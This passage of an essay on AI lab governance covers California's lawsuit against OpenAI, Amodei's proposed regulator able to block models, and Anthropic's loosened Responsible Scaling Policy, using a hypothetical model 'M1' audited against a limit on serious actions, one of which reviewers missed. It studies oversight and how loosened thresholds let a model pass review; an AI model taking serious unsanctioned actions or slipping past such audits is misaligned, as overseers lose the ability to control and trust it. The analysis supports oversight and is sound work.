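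Records may also end up in court. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's case relies on the older ideas of public nuisance and unfair business practices. The state says that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. It also complains that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state and published detailed reports. No court has tested the claims. A laboratory with good records could answer such a subpoena quickly, but some of its lawyers would probably prefer to have fewer records because of the legal risk.

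### A regulator that can say no

Auditors usually arrive after the decision has been made. In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that the US government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed mandatory safety tests (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). His November proposal also covers training and internal use. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests, and regulators could block a model if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards (InfoCom, 2026, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*). Companies that met the requirements would still be liable for harm.

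A power to block internal use is useful only if the regulator learns of the planned use before it begins. Brandt signed M1's record on a Friday afternoon and the engineers started on Monday morning. The law would need a notice period, perhaps ten working days for a model above a set threshold, after which the laboratory could proceed if the regulator had not objected. This wait would delay urgent security work, so the law would also need an emergency exception like the laboratory's own.

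Some critics think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Others doubt that Anthropic would accept a strong regulator in practice. According to thezvi, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would override much state law and set an "enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

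### When the laboratory rewrites the rule

Without such a regulator, the company being audited also writes the rules, and can change any that get in its way. Anthropic had promised to stop, on its own if necessary, when it couldn't show that its models' risks were under control. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that promise. thezvi says that people had relied on the promise when making important decisions. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and says Anthropic can change it at any time.

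Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. It also fits his belief that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices, and that this works much better when it is at the front of the field. A company that stopped alone would lose some of that influence while its rivals carried on. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every company should have to do. Amodei also points to costly decisions the company made anyway, such as keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026.

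That record deserves some weight, and so does Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model. But an auditor can't check a company's willingness to make sacrifices in the future. Under the old policy, an auditor could ask whether the safeguards were adequate and, if they weren't, whether Anthropic had stopped. The new policy still lets an auditor check that risk reports come out every three to six months and that senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had a chance to veto major advances. These checks are useful, but a company could pass all of them and continue with a model it couldn't show to be safe.

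Laboratories sometimes have good reason to change a rule, because they are still learning and some early rules were probably mistakes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from sensible revision unless the changes and the reasons are published. OpenAI promises to publish both within 30 days of a material update to its governance framework. It could therefore rely on a loosened rule for up to 30 days before telling the public.

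M1's laboratory should wait 30 days before applying a looser rule, and should never apply it to a move already under review. Stricter rules can take effect at once. Suppose that in mid-December, with the review nearly finished, someone had raised the limit on serious actions from 0.1% to 0.2%. M1 would then pass with its upper bound of 0.15%, even if the auditors later found the one action the reviewers had missed. The auditors should report the result under both limits and name the person who asked for the change.

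The directors could also abolish the waiting period. The laboratory can make that harder by writing the waiting period into its contracts with customers, who could then leave or sue if the laboratory changed the rules without notice.
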